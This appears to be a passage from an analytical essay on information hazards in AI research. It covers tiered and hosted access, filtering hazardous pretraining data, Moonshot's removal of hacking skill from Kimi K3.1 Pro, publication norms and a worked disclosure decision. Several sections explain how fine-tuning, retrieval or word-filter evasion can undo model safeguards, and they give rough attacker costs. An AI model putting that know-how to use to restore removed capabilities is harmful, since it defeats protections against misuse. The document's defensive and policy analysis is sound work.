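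Tiered access gets weaker as the list of users grows, for the same reason that the unilateralist's curse gets worse with more actors. Suppose each approved group has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the material in any year. With 20 groups, the chance of a leak within five years is 39 percent, and with 200 groups it is over 99 percent. These figures are hypothetical, but the first LLaMA model leaked within about a week when Meta shared it with approved researchers. A committee therefore has to strictly limit access to anything that would be disastrous if it leaked once, but can share material more widely if it would help an attacker only slightly.

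Companies can also vet people who use a hosted model. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for checking the identity of people who use biological design tools, because users can get around filters that look for forbidden words. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have set up programmes for trusted users of GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science. If someone abuses a hosted model, the company can withdraw their access, which it can't do once it has shared the model as a file. The company also decides who counts as trustworthy.

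### Removing hazardous material from training data

None of these checks works on an open-weight model after release. Developers have therefore tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. A program searched every document for words from a list, and in some versions a small AI model then checked part of the flagged material. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of documents from the main training data. The models trained on filtered data performed much worse on questions about biological threats than those trained on unfiltered data, and equally well on other subjects.

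The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Fine-tuning usually defeats other safeguards within a few hundred steps, or small adjustments of the weights, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning them on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly weakened another safeguard. But the filtered models could answer questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An attacker can therefore get around much of the protection by giving the model the right documents or connecting it to a search engine.

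Ten thousand steps is also cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. They also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at making predictions about viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins almost entirely restored their performance, and cost about $80 for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

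The cost of data may protect a filtered model better than the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset and tests they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. This protection doesn't extend to viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases. A developer considering a filter should therefore ask whether an attacker could easily collect what it removes.

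Newer methods make relearning slower. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual words and word fragments worked better than removing whole documents, and that the effect grew with model size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained a model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text, using medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. To restore a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $80 protein model, the attacker's cost would rise to $1,600, which might discourage a hobbyist but would not deter a government.

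Filtering also needs a clear set of data to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether a model could develop dangerous abilities from harmless data that passes the filter. This is a particular worry for persuasion, because a model learns to argue from newspapers, court judgments, advertisements and ordinary conversations. A developer can remove papers about a virus, but removing everything that teaches a model to argue would ruin its general writing ability.

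Research on better filters is itself a small information hazard, because authoritarian governments may also find filtering useful. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use the same methods to remove historical events or political viewpoints from a model. The paper expects only well-resourced actors to do this, because training a model from scratch is expensive.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of an open-weight model. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company had noticed this ability growing during training, although it had not set out to build a hacking model. It traced the growth to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

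Moonshot compared versions on its own test, which gives a model a program's source code and a short hint about a real flaw. The model must use the flaw to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
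| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The released model fails twice as often as the uncut version (19 percent of tasks instead of 9.5 percent). But the removal took away only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that further training would have added to Kimi K3's score, or about a sixth. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so the released model also kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot wanted the model to program well, which requires many of the same skills as hacking.

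Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid releasing an open model that extended what AI could do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its own figures, attackers could already download a slightly better model from DeepSeek. The release therefore probably added little risk, mainly because DeepSeek's model was already available and only partly because of the removal. Still, Moonshot published a comparison of the model with and without the safeguard, which few developers do and other companies could copy.

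### Authors, laboratories and journals

The researchers who write a paper make the first decision about what to withhold, and often the only one. They know the work best, but they also gain the most from publishing it. AI researchers commonly post a paper online before any journal has seen it, so a careful editor may receive it too late to withhold anything.

In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought might help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on it. The agreement was not legally binding. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped counter the unilateralist's curse, since a common rule makes it harder for an author to find the one editor who sees no danger. The agreement does not stop authors from publishing on their own websites.

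AI companies have more control because they employ the researchers and own the models. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress across the field. It does publish much safety research, and in 2026 it released its lattice results but withheld the cryptographic weaknesses it had found in systems now in use. Keeping its training methods secret also protects its revenue.

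Fortune (2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting. The company had been more open about some earlier research, including AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

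Safety could explain a delay in publishing a rival's weaknesses, if DeepMind told OpenAI about them and gave it time to fix them, but it can't explain hiding a poor result for Google's own model. A six-month embargo can serve either safety or competition, and outsiders can better judge which by what the company does during those months. A company concerned about misuse would presumably warn defenders and share the hazardous details with a few outside safety researchers who could check its reasoning, while a company concerned about competitors has no reason to do either.

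Strict rules may also lead some of a laboratory's staff to leave. Fortune reports that the research company Zeki links departures from DeepMind to its tighter rules. But a quarter of the people who left in the previous year went to Anthropic, which also withholds much of its capabilities research, so the rules are unlikely to be the main reason they left.

### Governments and the law

American law is strictest about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act classifies as "restricted data" all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and about producing the material for them, unless the government has removed it from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because it can be secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

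The government tested this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. A freelance writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. Bostrom and colleagues explain that the magazine wanted to publish it because its staff believed secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The staff accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but thought the benefits outweighed that risk.

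In March, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive* from publishing its article, reasoning that a mistaken ruling in the magazine's favour could contribute to nuclear war. American courts rarely allow the government to stop publication in advance, and the Supreme Court had refused to allow it for the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In September, a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published its article in November.

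No higher court ever decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional. The episode was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since the government had to stop everyone who could piece the design together, and one disclosure would be enough to release it. The lawsuit was also an attention hazard. Few people would have read Morland's article so carefully if the government hadn't suggested it was largely correct by going to court.

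American law has no equivalent category for AI research. The closest are export rules, which control the transfer of certain technologies to other countries and to foreigners inside the United States. These rules generally exempt information that is already public and basic research that scientists intend to publish. An engineer may need a licence to email a controlled chip design to one foreign colleague, but usually doesn't need one to publish the same kind of information worldwide.

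The government kept this exemption when it tried to control model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3's training used. The rule didn't apply to any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

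The exemption protects free speech and ordinary science, and it spares officials from trying to control files that anyone can download. It also means that export rules do almost nothing about information hazards, because a company can avoid them by publishing the information. A stricter national law would still face the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when countries make their own rules, the one with the most favorable view of an activity is the most likely to allow it.

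### A worked decision

Suppose five researchers at a British university have found a way to tailor messages with less computation. Existing systems have a large language model process a person's whole profile before it writes. The researchers trained a small program, called a selector, that uses 20 public posts to pick the most suitable of twelve arguments, so the large model has much less text to process. They tested it on 5,000 British volunteers and on 800 exiles from an authoritarian country. They now have a draft paper, the software, the trained selector, and records of which argument changed each person's mind.

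They first ask what the government of that country would gain. Sending a daily message to ten million people would take 400 tokens per message instead of 1,300, reducing the computing bill from $6,500 to $2,000 a day. A ministry that could afford $2,000 a day could probably afford $6,500, and tailoring adds little to persuasion. The idea scores low on the added-risk formula because it hardly changes what the government can do. The records of the exiles score much higher because the government would struggle to collect them itself.

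The researchers then consider the seven means in order. The first is not to do the work. It is too late for that, but they cancel a planned follow-up on which messages keep exiles away from protests, because the secret police would be its most eager readers.

Withholding the idea for long would achieve little, since anyone can already download a model that writes tailored messages. The researchers choose a 90-day delay because the messaging companies they consult need about two months to learn to detect the same twelve arguments coming from many accounts.

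The paper will describe the method and report its average effects so that other scientists can judge the claims. It will leave out the selector, the software that connects the selector to personal records, and any breakdown of which arguments worked on the exiles. A competent team with AI agents could rewrite the software in a few weeks, but to rebuild the selector, which was trained on the exiles' answers, it would have to find and test several hundred exiles.

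At the start of the 90 days, the researchers brief the messaging companies and two exile organisations. The exile organisations receive a plain description with invented examples, which they can pass on to their members without revealing how the selector works.

Tiered access suits the British records because other scientists have good reasons to study them and a leak would do limited damage. The researchers remove names and identifying details, and ask an independent committee to review requests. Even a single leak of the exiles' records would be unacceptable, so a second university checks the analysis under supervision, and the researchers then delete the individual records and the selector trained on them.

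They also consider hosted access. They decide against a public website that would tailor messages for anyone, because it would give the method to people with no technical skill. They do let approved scientists run their own calculations on the British records through the university's server, which returns only averages.

Removing the paper from the training data of future models would be pointless, because a model that had never seen it could still write tailored arguments, and a user could paste the paper into the conversation.

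Two of the five researchers would still prefer to publish everything. All five privately score both plans from −5 to +5 before anyone speaks, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others.

| Plan | Scores | Average | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | +3, +1, −2, −4, −5 | −1.4 | 2 of 5 |
| Publish with the limits above | +3, +3, +2, +1, −1 | +1.6 | 4 of 5 |

The group adopts the limited plan by majority and agrees to review it after a year. The first researcher would already have put the exiles' records online if each member could act alone, and the last would have stopped even the warning to the exile organisations if each had a veto. If another team has released an equivalent selector by the time of the review, the researchers can publish the British version of theirs, but the exiles' records will no longer exist.
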